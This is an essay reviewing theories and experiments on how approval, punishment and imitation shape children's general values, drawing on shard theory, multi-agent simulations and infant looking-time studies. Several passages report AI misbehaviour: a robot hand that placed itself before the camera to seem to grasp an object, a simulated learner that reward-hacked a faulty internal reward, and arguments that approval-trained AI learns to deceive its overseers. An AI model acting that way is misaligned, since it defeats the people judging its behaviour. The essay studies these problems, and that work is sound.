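In the comments, Byrnes objected to the emphasis on childhood. The author agreed that adults keep learning but replied that early learning can lead people into situations that preserve it. Someone who learns as a child that social rewards are the best kind might go into politics, which keeps providing them. Other people never discover what they missed, because an adult who didn't learn an instrument as a child, for example, faces years of practice before playing becomes enjoyable. Byrnes accepted that people can get stuck by never trying something, but he considered this the exception, while the author thought it was closer to the rule. Byrnes suspected that they had different activities in mind.

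If so, honesty looks more like his kind of case. Most adults have had many chances to try both lying and telling the truth, so they seem unlikely to get stuck through lack of experience. Another of Byrnes's readers suggested that early influence could also last because there are so many possible ways to live that a person may never try those very different from the one she started with, even if nothing stops her.

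Byrnes's criticism applies less to this proposal than to a theory that gives parents all the influence, because new partners can keep rewarding honesty. But if a girl stays honest because of those partners, her childhood explains very little of her honesty. A girl who grew up among liars and moved to an honest town at twenty should end up about as honest as she is, and a girl who moved from an honest town to a town of liars should gradually become dishonest. The claim that values persist holds only if early learning slows or stops that change.

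### Learning not to get caught

Punishment raises a different difficulty, because a parent can respond only to what she notices. If a boy breaks a cup and hides the pieces, and his mother punishes him when she finds them, he may learn to be careful with cups or to admit to accidents, but he may just as easily learn to find a better hiding place. Byrnes makes the same point about unnoticed misbehaviour, which gets the child what he wanted without any punishment.

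Hiding things is harder with more people around. Suppose each person has a 30 per cent chance of noticing the missing cup, independently of the others. The boy gets away with it 70 per cent of the time with one person around, and about 34 per cent of the time with three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). He may well stop hiding things, but only because he is too likely to be caught. If everyone went out for the afternoon, he would have no reason to own up.

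The objection also applies to the sorting claim. A lie that fools his mother, his grandmother and his teacher works with all of them. If behaviour becomes general because it works across partners, skilful deception should be as likely to become general as honesty, so working across partners can't be the whole explanation.

A close parallel comes from an AI training experiment in which a robot hand placed itself between the camera and an object, so that it seemed to be grasping the object. In the discussion of Pope and Turner's essay, a critic used this case to argue that values learned from approval will include a tendency to deceive whoever gives it. Another participant said that the reward should follow "the right thing for the right reasons". But parents would find this hard to do, because they see a child's reasons even less clearly than her behaviour.

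One answer is that most people find it too difficult to deceive others thoroughly. A contributor to the same discussion noted that even intelligent people who don't really care about others seem to give themselves away in small ways. Humans may have evolved while being judged by others about as clever as themselves, which would make it easier to have a good character than to fake one. The contributor called this armchair psychology. The argument is more convincing for adults who know each other well than for a child and an absent-minded teacher.

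Byrnes gives another answer, which is that children imagine how they look to people they admire. If they do, a child may imagine her grandmother noticing something that her grandmother actually missed, though she could also imagine her grandmother being fooled.

Praise for owning up avoids part of the problem, because nobody can give it until the child reveals what she did. But a child who wants praise could confess to small misdeeds and hide serious ones. To find out what she has learned, someone would have to see what she does after a serious misdeed that she could safely hide.

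### How a means becomes an end

Shard theory and Byrnes both assume that reward can produce new desires. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) asks how to tell a new desire from a new way of satisfying an old one. He distinguishes what a person believes about the consequences of her actions from what she finds desirable in itself. A child who learns that opening the fridge leads to chocolate has learned a means. If she came to enjoy opening the fridge even when it was empty, she would have acquired a new end. An action can also be both a means and an end, as when someone runs for health and for pleasure.

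The best test he describes involved rats. Parkinson and colleagues showed rats a visual cue followed by sugar water until the animals associated the two. They then gave the rats sugar water together with a chemical that made them ill, so they no longer wanted it. Finally, they gave them a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water. The rats pressed it anyway. If they had wanted the cue only as a way to get sugar water, they would have had no reason to press the lever. Psychologists use the term conditioned reinforcement for this process, in which a cue becomes desirable itself after being paired with something already desirable.

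The update rule alone couldn't explain how expected reward turns into a lasting concern, but conditioned reinforcement shows that learning can make something desirable in itself. A comparable test for the girl would be whether she still owns up to her grandmother after a quarrel has made her grandmother's thanks worthless to her. If she does, owning up may have become desirable in itself, although she might instead be trying to avoid punishment. Still, a visual cue is much simpler than honesty, and while the experiment shows that the rats wanted the cue for itself, it doesn't show how long they would have kept wanting it.

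Conditioned reinforcement can also happen by watching others. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) describes a study with three groups of children. One group saw a visual cue and then received a reward after doing something correctly, another watched other children go through this, and a control group saw neither cue nor reward. Later, both the rewarded children and those who had only watched were more likely than the control group to do something that produced the cue, even without a reward. Rigoli and Lennon think stories can have a similar effect, since a listener also learns what happened to someone else.

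Rigoli and Lennon distinguish this from imitative incentive learning, in which a child works out what other people want and comes to want it too. In one experiment, children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer in a task, and the discs made no difference to their performance. The children then saw other children receiving discs but couldn't see what those children were doing. Afterwards, the discs improved their performance on a new task. Rigoli and Lennon's interpretation is that the children inferred that their peers wanted the discs and so came to want them too.

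The result doesn't rule out that the children thought the discs must be useful for something. Rigoli and Lennon raise the same doubt about a person who copies a prestigious person's haircut. The copier may have come to like the haircut for itself, or may want it because it will make people like him. They say that researchers don't yet know when copying prestigious people makes someone value new things for their own sake.

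For the proposal, the two processes differ in what the people around a child have to do. In conditioned reinforcement, people need to respond well when the girl owns up, or when she sees someone else do so. In imitative incentive learning, she only needs to see that people care about honesty, even if nobody ever responds to her own. Having several partners could help in either case. Research on imitation suggests that people are more likely to copy those who are similar to them, skilled or of high status, and that children are especially likely to copy people who mean to teach them. The two processes would therefore have opposite effects if many unremarkable people rewarded a behaviour and one admired person shunned it.

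Rigoli and Lennon expect the processes to diverge when a society changes. New circumstances bring new rewards and punishments, which push people towards new values, while imitation of those around them preserves the old ones. In their example of serfs in medieval France, the local lord punished disobedience, and they propose that this experience led serfs to value obedience in itself. Fear of a sanction would then have turned into a value, which would answer the worry about getting caught. But they present the example as hypothetical, and it would be hard to tell from historical records whether serfs valued obedience or obeyed only when the lord's men were watching.

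Rigoli and Byrnes define "reward function" differently, which explains much of the apparent conflict between Rigoli's claim that learning alters it and Byrnes's view that it is inborn. Rigoli uses the term for everything a person finds desirable in itself, including what she has learned to want. Byrnes uses it only for the signals from inborn drives and places learned desires in the learning subsystem. They could still disagree about whether a learned desire lasts once those signals stop supporting it.

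### Approval as a way of spreading norms

The theories so far concern what happens within one person. Cadenas (2023), in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, argues that approval and disapproval can also pass norms from one generation to the next. By "norm" he means only a rule that describes a regularity in behaviour, so his argument could apply to human ancestors with little or no language, since a cry of disapproval would be enough to pass on such a rule.

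He argues that learning from approval is safer than learning by trial and error. A child who finds out for herself that a mushroom is poisonous may die, but a parent's scolding can teach her the same lesson with only some distress. Approval can also come immediately. A farmer whose crop fails can't easily tell whether to blame the seed, the soil, the weather or his technique, but an experienced neighbour can show displeasure while the farmer is still planting. People who responded to approval also gained allies. In mobile foraging groups, which can carry few possessions, a good reputation may have been someone's most valuable asset.

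These arguments seem circular, because a scolding is useful only if the person scolding wants the child to do well, and approval is most beneficial in a community that already has norms. Cadenas responds with the philosopher Kim Sterelny's account of early collective hunting. All the hunters were present when the group divided the meat, so the others could see if someone took too much, and weapons made bullying risky. Parents therefore had reason to discourage greed in their children, and a norm of fair shares could start without any earlier norms.

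Byrnes thinks approval feels good because of an inborn circuit, while Cadenas proposes that babies learn to value it. When a carer is content, warmth, food and gentle touch tend to follow, and when she is upset, there may be shouting. Cadenas suggests that a baby who notices these connections comes to value other people's pleasure for its own sake. If so, a baby with several carers might learn to value people's pleasure in general, while a baby with one carer might learn to value only hers. Cadenas doesn't draw this conclusion, but it would mean that the number of carers matters before a child learns any particular norm.

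Cadenas applies his theory to divination. The Kantu of Kalimantan, in Indonesian Borneo, watch the behaviour of birds to decide where to plant. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has suggested that this helps them by making their choices random, which prevents mistakes such as assuming that a recently flooded field won't flood again. Failure rarely discredits a practice like this, since the diviner may have performed the ritual incorrectly. Cadenas adds that people approve of those who consult the birds and disapprove of those who try something else, which keeps the practice going whether or not it works.

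Approval can therefore spread almost anything. This fits Byrnes's view of fashions in clothes, but it makes it harder to explain why honesty would become a general value and bird-watching a local custom. Cadenas doesn't claim to explain the difference. He also gives inner motivation a relatively small role, since other people's behaviour and reactions already represent the norm and give people a motive to follow it. His account is a philosophical argument about how norms could have spread, and it supports the reward claim much more than the persistence claim.

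### What alignment researchers conclude about AI

A podcast interview with Pope (AXRP, 2023) introduces shard theory as a view of AI alignment that focuses on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. Some of the theory's supporters are hopeful because developers choose the training signal and can reinforce cooperation directly, whereas parents have limited control over the rewards in a child's brain.

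A critic replied that people remain cooperative because they live among others who can respond to what they do, and that this wouldn't hold for a machine much more powerful than the people around it. A defender answered that people become more considerate through the changes that rewards produce in their brains, and that equal power doesn't matter in itself. The task, then, is to find rewards that produce similar changes in a machine. On deception, the defender argued that if human values come from something like training on approval, anyone who thinks such training must fail has to explain why it worked for humans.

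Byrnes's explanation is that a machine wouldn't have the inborn drives that make approval matter to a child. He therefore asks whether engineers should build in something like Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. They could set the machine to see everyone as a friend, so that it never enjoyed anyone's suffering. He thinks it could still oppose bullies out of concern for their victims. But he suspects that a machine without any spite might misread people who feel it, and that a small amount might be necessary, perhaps only during training.

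Byrnes is also unsure how well Approval Reward would work in a machine with far more power than the people around it. Powerful people often surround themselves with flatterers, and he thinks Approval Reward helps to explain why, because flattery feels good and powerful people can choose their company.

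## Mathematical models and computer simulations

A mathematical model of this kind of learning must specify what a child records about the people she knows and how she uses those records when she meets someone new. The claim that learning from many partners produces general values depends on these choices at least as much as on the rewards.

### Three children and a stranger

The following example and its numbers are made up for illustration. A child can try to get what she wants by sharing her toys or by whining, and the people around her respond differently.

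| Behaviour | Grandparent | Parent | Playmate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Whining | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | about 0.03 |

Ana has only ever known her grandparent. Whining has earned her 1.0 and sharing 0.6, so when a stranger comes to visit, she whines.

Ben knows all three people and keeps a separate record for each. He whines to his grandparent and shares with his parent and his playmate. He has no record for the stranger, so he expects nothing from whining or sharing and might try either.

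Cleo has had the same experiences as Ben and keeps the same three records, but she uses their average for someone new, so she shares with the stranger. She still whines to her grandparent, because she has a record for that grandparent.

Cleo behaves as the proposal predicts, sharing with people in general but whining with only one person. She and Ben received identical rewards, and they differ only because Cleo assumes that a new person will probably be like the people she already knows. The update rule does not specify whether an afternoon with a grandparent and an afternoon with a stranger count as the same situation. A theory of how habits become general therefore needs to include an assumption that people are alike, in addition to reward. Children might be born with this assumption or learn it from experience.

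If a child does make the assumption, several partners can teach her something that one can't. Suppose people differ from one another with variance τ² (tau squared), and each person's responses vary from day to day with variance σ² (sigma squared). A child averages N rewards, spread evenly over J people, to predict how a new person from the same population will usually respond. Her expected squared error is:

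τ² + τ²/J + σ²/N

If both variances are 1, twelve rewards from one person leave an error of 2.08, and twelve rewards from three people leave 1.42. Even 1,200 rewards from one person only reduce the error to 2.00, because the child learns more and more about that person and hardly anything about anyone else. The breadth claim needs an advantage like this, which doesn't come from a larger amount of reward. The advantage disappears if everyone responds alike, because τ² is then zero and twelve rewards from one person are as informative as twelve from three.

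Cleo can also see that her three partners roughly agree about sharing but disagree sharply about whining, so she can be confident about sharing and cautious about whining. Ana could whine to her grandparent for years without learning how much people differ about it.

Cleo's behavior also depends on which people she averages over. If the stranger is elderly and she groups people by age, she will rely on her experience with her grandparent and whine. Grouping people by kind would teach her something like a role, so the sorting claim needs a separate assumption about which people resemble each other.

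Now suppose a convincing denial of blame earns 0.8 from all three partners. Denial has a higher average than sharing, and the partners all agree on it, so the test of breadth makes it the best candidate for a general value. The test favors whatever pleases people, even if it isn't good. A fourth partner who sees through the denial and responds with −1.0 would bring the average down to 0.35. Cleo might then be honest with strangers, but she would still lie to the three people who believe her.

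### A substitute for praise

Cleo's averages are still only forecasts of how other people will respond, and they would sink towards zero if people stopped responding. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, designed an artificial learner that avoids this by rewarding itself when its caregiver is away. It tries to get as much as possible of the following total:

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

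R_e is the reward from the environment, R_s is the social reward from a caregiver, and R_i is a reward the learner generates internally. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent, so the internal reward replaces the social reward whenever she is absent.

The learner moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square in random places. Each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045. When it reaches the green square, the caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 and a new grid appears. Reaching the square brings no other reward, so it is a reasonable model of anything a child does only because people approve.

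An ordinary reward learner with no internal reward improved steadily and came close to the best possible performance while the caregiver was present. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes of 20 steps each, the learner's performance quickly fell to zero. This extinction is expected, because walking then brought only penalties.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then added an internal social reward model, a neural network that stores the caregiver's rewards and learns to predict them from the situation and the action. After the caregiver leaves, the network's predictions serve as R_i. The learner with this model kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

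In the update rule, a forecast of praise is only an expectation. Here it is also a reward, which is one way to get from expected reward to something more like a lasting concern. But the learner keeps its goal because the network is designed to learn only while the caregiver is present, so her absence counts as missing information rather than a long run of zeros. A child could reasonably make the same distinction between a grandmother who is away and one who no longer cares. Oddly, if the grandmother is in the room but has stopped responding, P is 1 and R_s is 0, so the internal reward is switched off and extinction sets in again. The model also does not include new partners with other tastes, so it does not address Byrnes's objection to lasting childhood learning.

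The internal reward also helped in unfamiliar grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained learners for 6,000 episodes in grids with one obstacle, then removed the caregiver and gave them another 6,000 episodes in grids with five. They compared the learner that relied on its internal reward with one whose habits were fixed and one that still received the caregiver's real rewards. The learner with the internal reward did significantly better than the one with fixed habits. It did not differ significantly from the one with real rewards, but with only ten runs of each, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

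Rong and Kleiman-Weiner explain why this might happen. A learner that relies on habit has to get a whole sequence of moves right, and that sequence may fail in another maze. The reward model only has to evaluate one action in one situation. A learner that knows the green square is worth reaching can work out a new route to it. This is a good reason to expect values to generalize better than habits, but here the goal carried over to new settings after lessons from a single caregiver.

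The learner went wrong when it had too little feedback. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the reward model on one twelfth of the data, and after the caregiver left, the learner's internal reward rose while it reached the green square less often. It had found a loop of movements that its faulty model scored highly, and it repeated the loop without ever reaching the goal. AI researchers call this reward hacking. A child might make a similar mistake by concluding from a few thank-yous that looking sorry is what matters.

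Each doubling of the number of rewards the model received as feedback cut its error about tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a child is ready for independence when the benefit of one more piece of feedback is smaller than the burden on the caregiver and the child.

In their last experiment, a boulder blocks another player's way to the green square, and the learner can pick it up and move it. The caregiver rewards the learner only when the other player reaches the square, and she leaves after 2,400 episodes. The ordinary learner soon stops helping, while the learner with the internal reward keeps clearing the way in grids it has never seen. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the warm glow people feel when they are kind. The comparison is generous, since the learner doesn't need to know that the other player wants anything. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also point out that a caregiver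 might more naturally praise the learner as soon as the boulder is out of the way. Their learner would then conclude that moving boulders was the goal, because it can't tell approval of a means from approval of an end.

All these experiments have one caregiver, so they don't test breadth or sorting, though they are relevant to the claims about reward and persistence. If three caregivers trained the same network, it would average their rewards, because it takes in the situation and the action but not who is watching. It would then share with strangers as Cleo does, but it couldn't learn to whine only to the grandparent. If it also took in who was watching, it could learn a separate response for each person, and its behaviour towards a stranger would depend on how it generalised from one person to another. Both versions would rely on the assumption that people are alike.

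A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient, and this one shows that a learner driven by social reward need not drift back to indifference once it is alone. But it can't show that children use the same mechanism, because other mechanisms may produce the same behaviour. For example, a learner with no inner reward would also keep its old habits in a familiar grid if it stopped learning when its caregiver left. Only evidence from children can show which of these mechanisms they use, if either.

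### Working out what people value

Seven years earlier, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) proposed a theory in which reward plays a much smaller part. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, they describe a child who watches how several people treat others and works out what each of them values.

In the model, a person choosing what to do weighs her own welfare against other people's. How much she counts another person's welfare depends on which of six principles apply to their relationship and how much weight she gives each one. The principles are concern for oneself, for family, for one's own group, for everyone, for people with whom one exchanges favours, and for members of a wider cooperative community. If an aunt gives up something to help a cousin but not a neighbour, she probably gives family a high weight. A child who has worked this out can predict how the aunt will treat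 a relative the child has never met.

The child uses Bayesian inference to work out the weights from the choices she has seen. The inference is hierarchical, so she learns about individuals and their group at the same time. The model assumes that people's weights follow a bell curve around a group norm. She can therefore use her aunt's choices to learn about the norm, and use the norm to estimate the weights of people she hasn't met.

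This is Cleo's assumption in mathematical form. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues state it explicitly and mention alternatives, such as a learner who expects one norm for all of humanity. They are committed to some hierarchy but regard the exact formulas as provisional.

One simulation tested the inference on an artificial society of 20 people in two groups. A learner watched between 500 and 2,000 decisions, mostly by her own family and group, such as whether to give up some welfare so that somebody else could gain more. She quickly worked out what those people valued but remained very unsure about the other group. No two decisions were exactly alike, so simply recording which behaviour had earned which reward would have helped her little.

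The model needs a second step because a learner can know what people value without sharing their values. In this step, she moves her own weights towards those of the people she cares about, giving more influence to those she cares about more. Suppose she cares twice as much about her grandmother as about her brother. If her grandmother gives family a weight of 0.6 and her brother gives it 0.3, she will settle on 0.5.

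A learner may start out attached to only one carer. But if that carer values the family's wider group, the learner comes to value its members too, and their values then influence her own. The number of people who shape her values therefore depends partly on whom she first loved. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, learners with a strong first attachment took on their carer's values almost unchanged, while those with a weak one ended up near the average of their group. Minsky expected something similar of imprimers, but in this model the influence comes from the carer's values, not her praise.

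Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner stores an instance of praise as a reward, while the child in the 2017 model would treat it as evidence of what the person giving it cares about. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention punishment by a stranger and by someone the child loves, and suggest that the loved one's punishment could change the child's values because it reveals what the loved one values.

Inferring values could also avoid the problem of the convincing denial. Cleo's grandparent is pleased to hear that she didn't break the vase, but the grandparent's conduct and anger at discovered lies may show that they value honesty highly. A child who adopts what people value has no reason to adopt whatever pleases them. However, a child who infers values from conduct will also notice when adults lie. The 2017 model would need an extra principle to cover honesty, because it deals only with weighing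 one person's welfare against another's.

Averaging can't produce a value that nobody around the child already holds, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add a wish for consistency. For example, a father who looks down on gay people may discover that his son is gay. He can make his principles fit his love for his son by giving more weight to everyone's welfare and less to his own group's, but he might instead make an exception for his son or love him less.

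They simulated this process, beginning with a society that cared mainly about family and group. In each generation, some people became attached to one extra person. When people chose that person at random and 5 per cent formed such attachments, values barely changed. At 15 per cent, the society came to favour impartial concern after many generations, and at 25 per cent it did so after only three. But when people mostly became attached to those they met often, who tended to belong to their own group, the change took about ten generations even at 25 per cent.

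In this model, the variety of a person's partners matters more than their number. One friend outside her group might give her reason to revise her preference for that group, but a dozen more cousins would not. This agrees with Mead's remark that a wider society needs more general ideas, and it suggests that the usual claim, that more partners produce more general values, is too simple.

Much of the model's success comes from what its designers built into it. The simulated child starts with the six principles and only has to learn their weights. She also already knows who is family and who belongs to which group. Her weights are the same in every setting, whereas real people change theirs with their role. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of a parent who puts her own child first at home but has to treat all the children equally when she accompanies a school trip. They leave such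 cases for later work, so the model does little to explain how people sort values by role or setting.

### Learning from punishment in a group

In the models described so far, the people around the learner have fixed tastes, but in a real community everyone is learning at once and the norms can change. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) simulates such a community with agents that plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone would eat better if they all planted the same one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Each agent would also rather eat than plant.

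Agents can punish one another with a beam that freezes the target for a while. An agent takes on the colour of the berries it last planted and may turn grey after eating, so the others can see who has been eating berries without helping to plant them.

Each agent has a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent is looking at. The classifier learns from a public record of every punishment in the community. The agent receives a small reward for punishing when its classifier predicts disapproval and a penalty for punishing otherwise. The classifier is somewhat like Mead's generalized other, because it represents what the community as a whole disapproves of, without a separate record for each member.

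Over 20 runs, groups with classifiers were more likely to settle on one colour than groups without them, and they earned more even after losses from being punished. They punished no more often but apparently more usefully, by aiming at agents that planted the wrong colour or didn't plant at all.

Vinitsky and colleagues also tried letting each agent learn only from punishments it had observed itself. They did this in a second game, in which agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up so that apples will grow. These groups still did better than groups without classifiers, but not as well as groups with the full public record. Agents with the public record saw more punishments as well as punishments by more agents, so this result doesn't clearly support the breadth claim. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that having fewer examples made the norm harder to learn.

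Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant a lot of blue early on and punished those who planted nothing, their classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and punishment then kept the norm in place. Cadenas argued that approval can keep a useless practice going. In this simulation, disapproval sustained a norm even though every agent would have been better off with another colour. General agreement is therefore poor evidence that a norm is good, or even that anyone likes it.

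The norms lasted only because Vinitsky and colleagues stopped the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When the classifiers kept learning in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose sharply and then collapsed. The researchers aren't certain why. A classifier may lose the ability to judge a kind of misbehaviour once everyone has given it up, which would let the misbehaviour return. Or agents may have continued to punish cooperative neighbours by accident, and the classifiers learned to recommend this. Whatever the cause, the simulation needed something close to the "learn-then-get-stuck" process that Byrnes rejects. This makes it harder to argue that norms will last as long as people keep responding to one another.

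The wish to punish what the group punishes was also part of the design. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) replaced this wish with a direct reward for punishing offenders. Its agents collect 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind is poisonous, but its effect starts only 100 steps later, when it cuts the value of every further berry to 1 point. By then an agent has eaten many other berries and can hardly tell which one caused the loss.

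In some groups, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. The program marked any agent that ate one, and all the other agents could see the mark. An agent lost 35 points when it was punished. An agent that punished a marked neighbour gained 15 points overall, while one that punished an innocent neighbour lost 20. The taboo helped because punishment came soon after the mistake, while the poison took effect later. This is close to Cadenas's argument that being scolded is a less harmful way to learn than eating a poisonous mushroom.

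In other groups, a second taboo covered a harmless berry. In the middle stages of learning, agents in these groups learned to punish and to comply faster and more reliably. Köster and colleagues had predicted that the extra rule would give agents more chances to practise punishing offenders, a skill they could then use to enforce the rule that mattered. The journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, also concludes that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to follow norms in general.

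If children learn in a similar way, table manners and dress codes may help them learn more important rules. But until an agent has discovered the poison for itself, it cannot tell the two taboos apart, because breaking either one brings the same mark and punishment. The proposal has the same difficulty distinguishing values from conventions.

### Learning by watching

Other simulations leave out praise and punishment and let agents learn from what others do. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* included some learners that copied the worth of an expert's actions and others that only tended to move towards the expert. Among those that moved towards the expert, learners without a map of their surroundings did worse after the expert had gone than learners that had never seen an expert. Those that had built up a map kept improving and eventually overtook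 the learners that had copied the worth of actions. How much someone gains from following another person may therefore depend on what they come to understand along the way.

A child also has to learn when to follow others. *Learning Together, Better, Faster* (Barfuss, Tittel and Mann, 2026) shows that agents can learn this through ordinary reward learning. Two agents guess which of two conditions the world is in. Each gets an unreliable clue, and the second to guess also sees the first one's choice. Without being told to copy, agents developed rules such as copying when their own clue was weak, and they earned up to 14 per cent more reward than agents learning alone. Pairs with a reliable internal model of the world mostly learned about twice as fast as single agents, but pairs without one learned more slowly.

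The study suggests that children need not be born with rules about whom to copy. But it concerns facts, and both agents gain from the same right answer. When a child copies what a playmate cares about, rather than his choice of ice-cream stall, there may be no later reward that shows whether the playmate was right.

*How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?* (Liao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) models values more directly. The study used GPT-4o, a language model, to play seven members of an imaginary tribe who could share food, form alliances, overuse resources or rob each other. Each evening, the members read a report of the day's events and revised what they valued. When a generous elder lived among them, their stated values became more cooperative within about ten days, and by the end of the month robbery and exploitation had fallen by about 65 per cent.

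Adding a warlord called Korg as a second role model left the tribe less cooperative than it had been with Yuri alone, including the members who had started out cooperative. Liao and colleagues conclude that conflicting role models hinder agreement, which is what Minsky feared for a child with conflicting imprimers. But Korg was also a bad role model, so his influence alone could have lowered cooperation. To test whether the number of role models matters, they would need to compare a tribe with several role models who agree to a tribe that sees a single role model just as often. They also ran each version only three times. The characters were generated by a language model trained on many stories about wise elders and brutal warlords, so they may have been following a familiar plot instead of learning.

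Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, began by asking 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States to play a cooking game in which each player makes onion soup. The participant's onions were close to the stove and the other player's were far away. Participants could pass onions to the other player, but this took time away from making their own soup. In the first round, Latino participants gave away 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants 0.14. The other player was actually a computer program. In a later round, participants whom the program had helped shared about twice as much as before, while those it hadn't helped shared about the same amount as before.

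Oliveira and colleagues then trained one AI agent on each group's play using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. The agent trained on Latino participants valued sharing more than the agent trained on White participants, and the difference held in six new kitchen layouts without further training. It also appeared in a quite different task, in which an agent decides whether to keep its money or donate some to a poorer agent.

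This looks like a value carrying over from one setting to another, and Oliveira and colleagues compare it with how a child absorbs the values of her culture. But the researchers had already sorted the participants into two groups and pooled everyone within each, so the agent never had to decide which people were alike. They also specified by hand that an onion in the kitchen and money in the donation task were both a "resource". A child who has learned to share toys with her brother has to work out for herself that lending a classmate a pencil is the same sort of act.

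## Experiments on social prediction and reward in early life

The simulated learners were programmed to predict praise. Experiments can test whether children also predict how people will respond, and whether praise still affects their behavior after it stops. Most of the prediction studies involve infants too young to talk, while most of the praise studies involve children old enough to give away money or tidy up toys.

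### Whom infants expect to comfort someone

Researchers use where infants look, and for how long, to infer what they expect. In some experiments, infants watch a whole event and usually look longer if the ending surprises them. In others, the film freezes before anyone acts, and infants tend to look towards the person they expect to act. A long look can therefore mean surprise or anticipation, depending on whether the event is over.

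Jin and colleagues showed infants as young as four months a woman who either comforted a crying baby or ignored it. According to *Early Threads of Connection* (Steele, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), the infants expected her to comfort the baby. They did not expect her to respond when the baby laughed, so they weren't simply assuming that adults go to babies.

In 2026, Hu, Kim and colleagues reported similar results from more than 75 infants tested at 6, 9 and 12 months. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Do infants expect caregivers to comfort crying babies?*, a press release about the study, describes videos in which a woman was doing household chores when a baby began to cry. At all three ages, infants looked longer when she carried on with the chores than when she went to the baby.

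These results concern how people in general respond to crying, but the prediction claim is about particular people. An experiment in *Early concepts of intimacy* (Thomas, Woo and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to testing that claim. Infants aged 8.5 to 10 months watched two women interact with a puppet. One woman chewed a slice of orange, put it in the puppet's mouth and then put it back in her own. The other rolled a ball back and forth with the puppet. Then the puppet sat between the women and cried, both women turned towards it, and the picture froze. Sixteen of the 20 infants looked first at the woman who had shared the orange.

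The infants seem to have expected this woman to comfort this particular puppet. They looked at both women equally when both played peek-a-boo, which suggests they didn't just like her better. They didn't expect her to respond when a new puppet cried, so they probably hadn't decided that she was kind to everyone. Nor did they expect her to respond when the original puppet asked for a ball or made a meaningless sound.

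The result came from only 20 infants, so another laboratory needed to check it. Ciftci, Kominsky and Csibra (2025), in *Do infants use cues of saliva-sharing to infer close relationships?*, repeated the experiment in Austria with the same videos and an eye-tracker. They registered their plan and analysis in advance.

| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Infants | 20 | 50 |
| Looked first at the woman who shared the orange | 80% | 58% |
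| Average share of looking time spent on her, puppet crying | 67% | 59% |
| Average share of looking time spent on her, peek-a-boo | 49% | 48% |

The first-look result did not replicate, since 29 infants out of 50 is close to chance. The looking-time result did replicate, with data about 14 times more probable if infants had a preference than if they had none, although the effect was only about half as large as in the original. Ciftci and colleagues suggest that looking time is the better measure because it draws on many moments, while a first look is a single yes-or-no event.

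They also doubt that the infants were responding to saliva. The infants couldn't see any, and may have noticed only that one woman fed the puppet. This makes little difference to the prediction claim, because either way infants used what they had seen of two individuals to predict how one would treat the other.

Imitation can lead infants to make the same kind of prediction. In *Infants Infer Social Relationships Between Individuals Who Engage in Imitative Social Interactions*, Steele and colleagues showed infants and toddlers a character and a puppet, one of which had copied the other. The children expected each to respond to the other's distress, regardless of which one had done the copying. They did not expect a response when someone new was upset.

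Steele and colleagues tested whether infants also expect care to go in one direction, from large to small. They showed 49 infants, nearly all between eight and ten months old, a small cartoon character that danced in turn with a large character and with another small one. When the first character then cried, infants spent 64 per cent of their looking time on the large character if the dancers had touched, and 57 per cent if they had not. The 57 per cent result is too close to half to show a preference.

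The researchers conclude that infants expected the large character to help only after seeing it touch the small one. The evidence for "only" is weak, because a direct comparison of the two versions found no clear difference, and the first looks were also inconclusive. Thomas, Steele and colleagues (2025) later wrote in *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?* that infants looked "first and longer" at the large character, but the looking times support only "longer".

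In a second experiment, with 46 other infants, the crying character was large, and infants looked equally at the large and small characters beside it. This fits the idea that infants don't expect small characters to look after large ones, but infants who didn't understand the scene might also have looked equally at both, which weakens the evidence. Infants also showed no clear expectation about who would respond when the character in the middle asked for strawberries, perhaps because they didn't understand the request.

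### Where the expectations come from

Infants can form expectations about particular people, but the prediction claim also requires that they learn these expectations from how people respond. Thomas and colleagues describe an infant who could do this with the least understanding. She finds that screaming tends to bring a face and then relief, so she screams when she is hungry. She doesn't need to know what a mother is or why the mother comes. The infants in the orange experiment must have known more, since nothing that happened between the women and the puppet had brought them relief.

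Some of the best evidence for learning comes from differences between infants. Johnson and colleagues showed 12- to 16-month-olds a cartoon in which a large and a small character moved apart and the small one then cried. Infants who were securely attached to a parent, meaning roughly that they could rely on the parent for comfort, looked longer if the large character failed to return, but insecurely attached infants did not.

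A later study, *Cradle of Social Knowledge* (Spokes and Spelke, 2017), tested whom infants expect a baby to approach. Securely attached infants looked longer when the baby approached a character that didn't respond to it than when it approached one that did. Insecurely attached infants showed the opposite pattern, as if they were surprised to see a baby approach someone responsive. We would expect this if infants learn how carers behave from their own carers.

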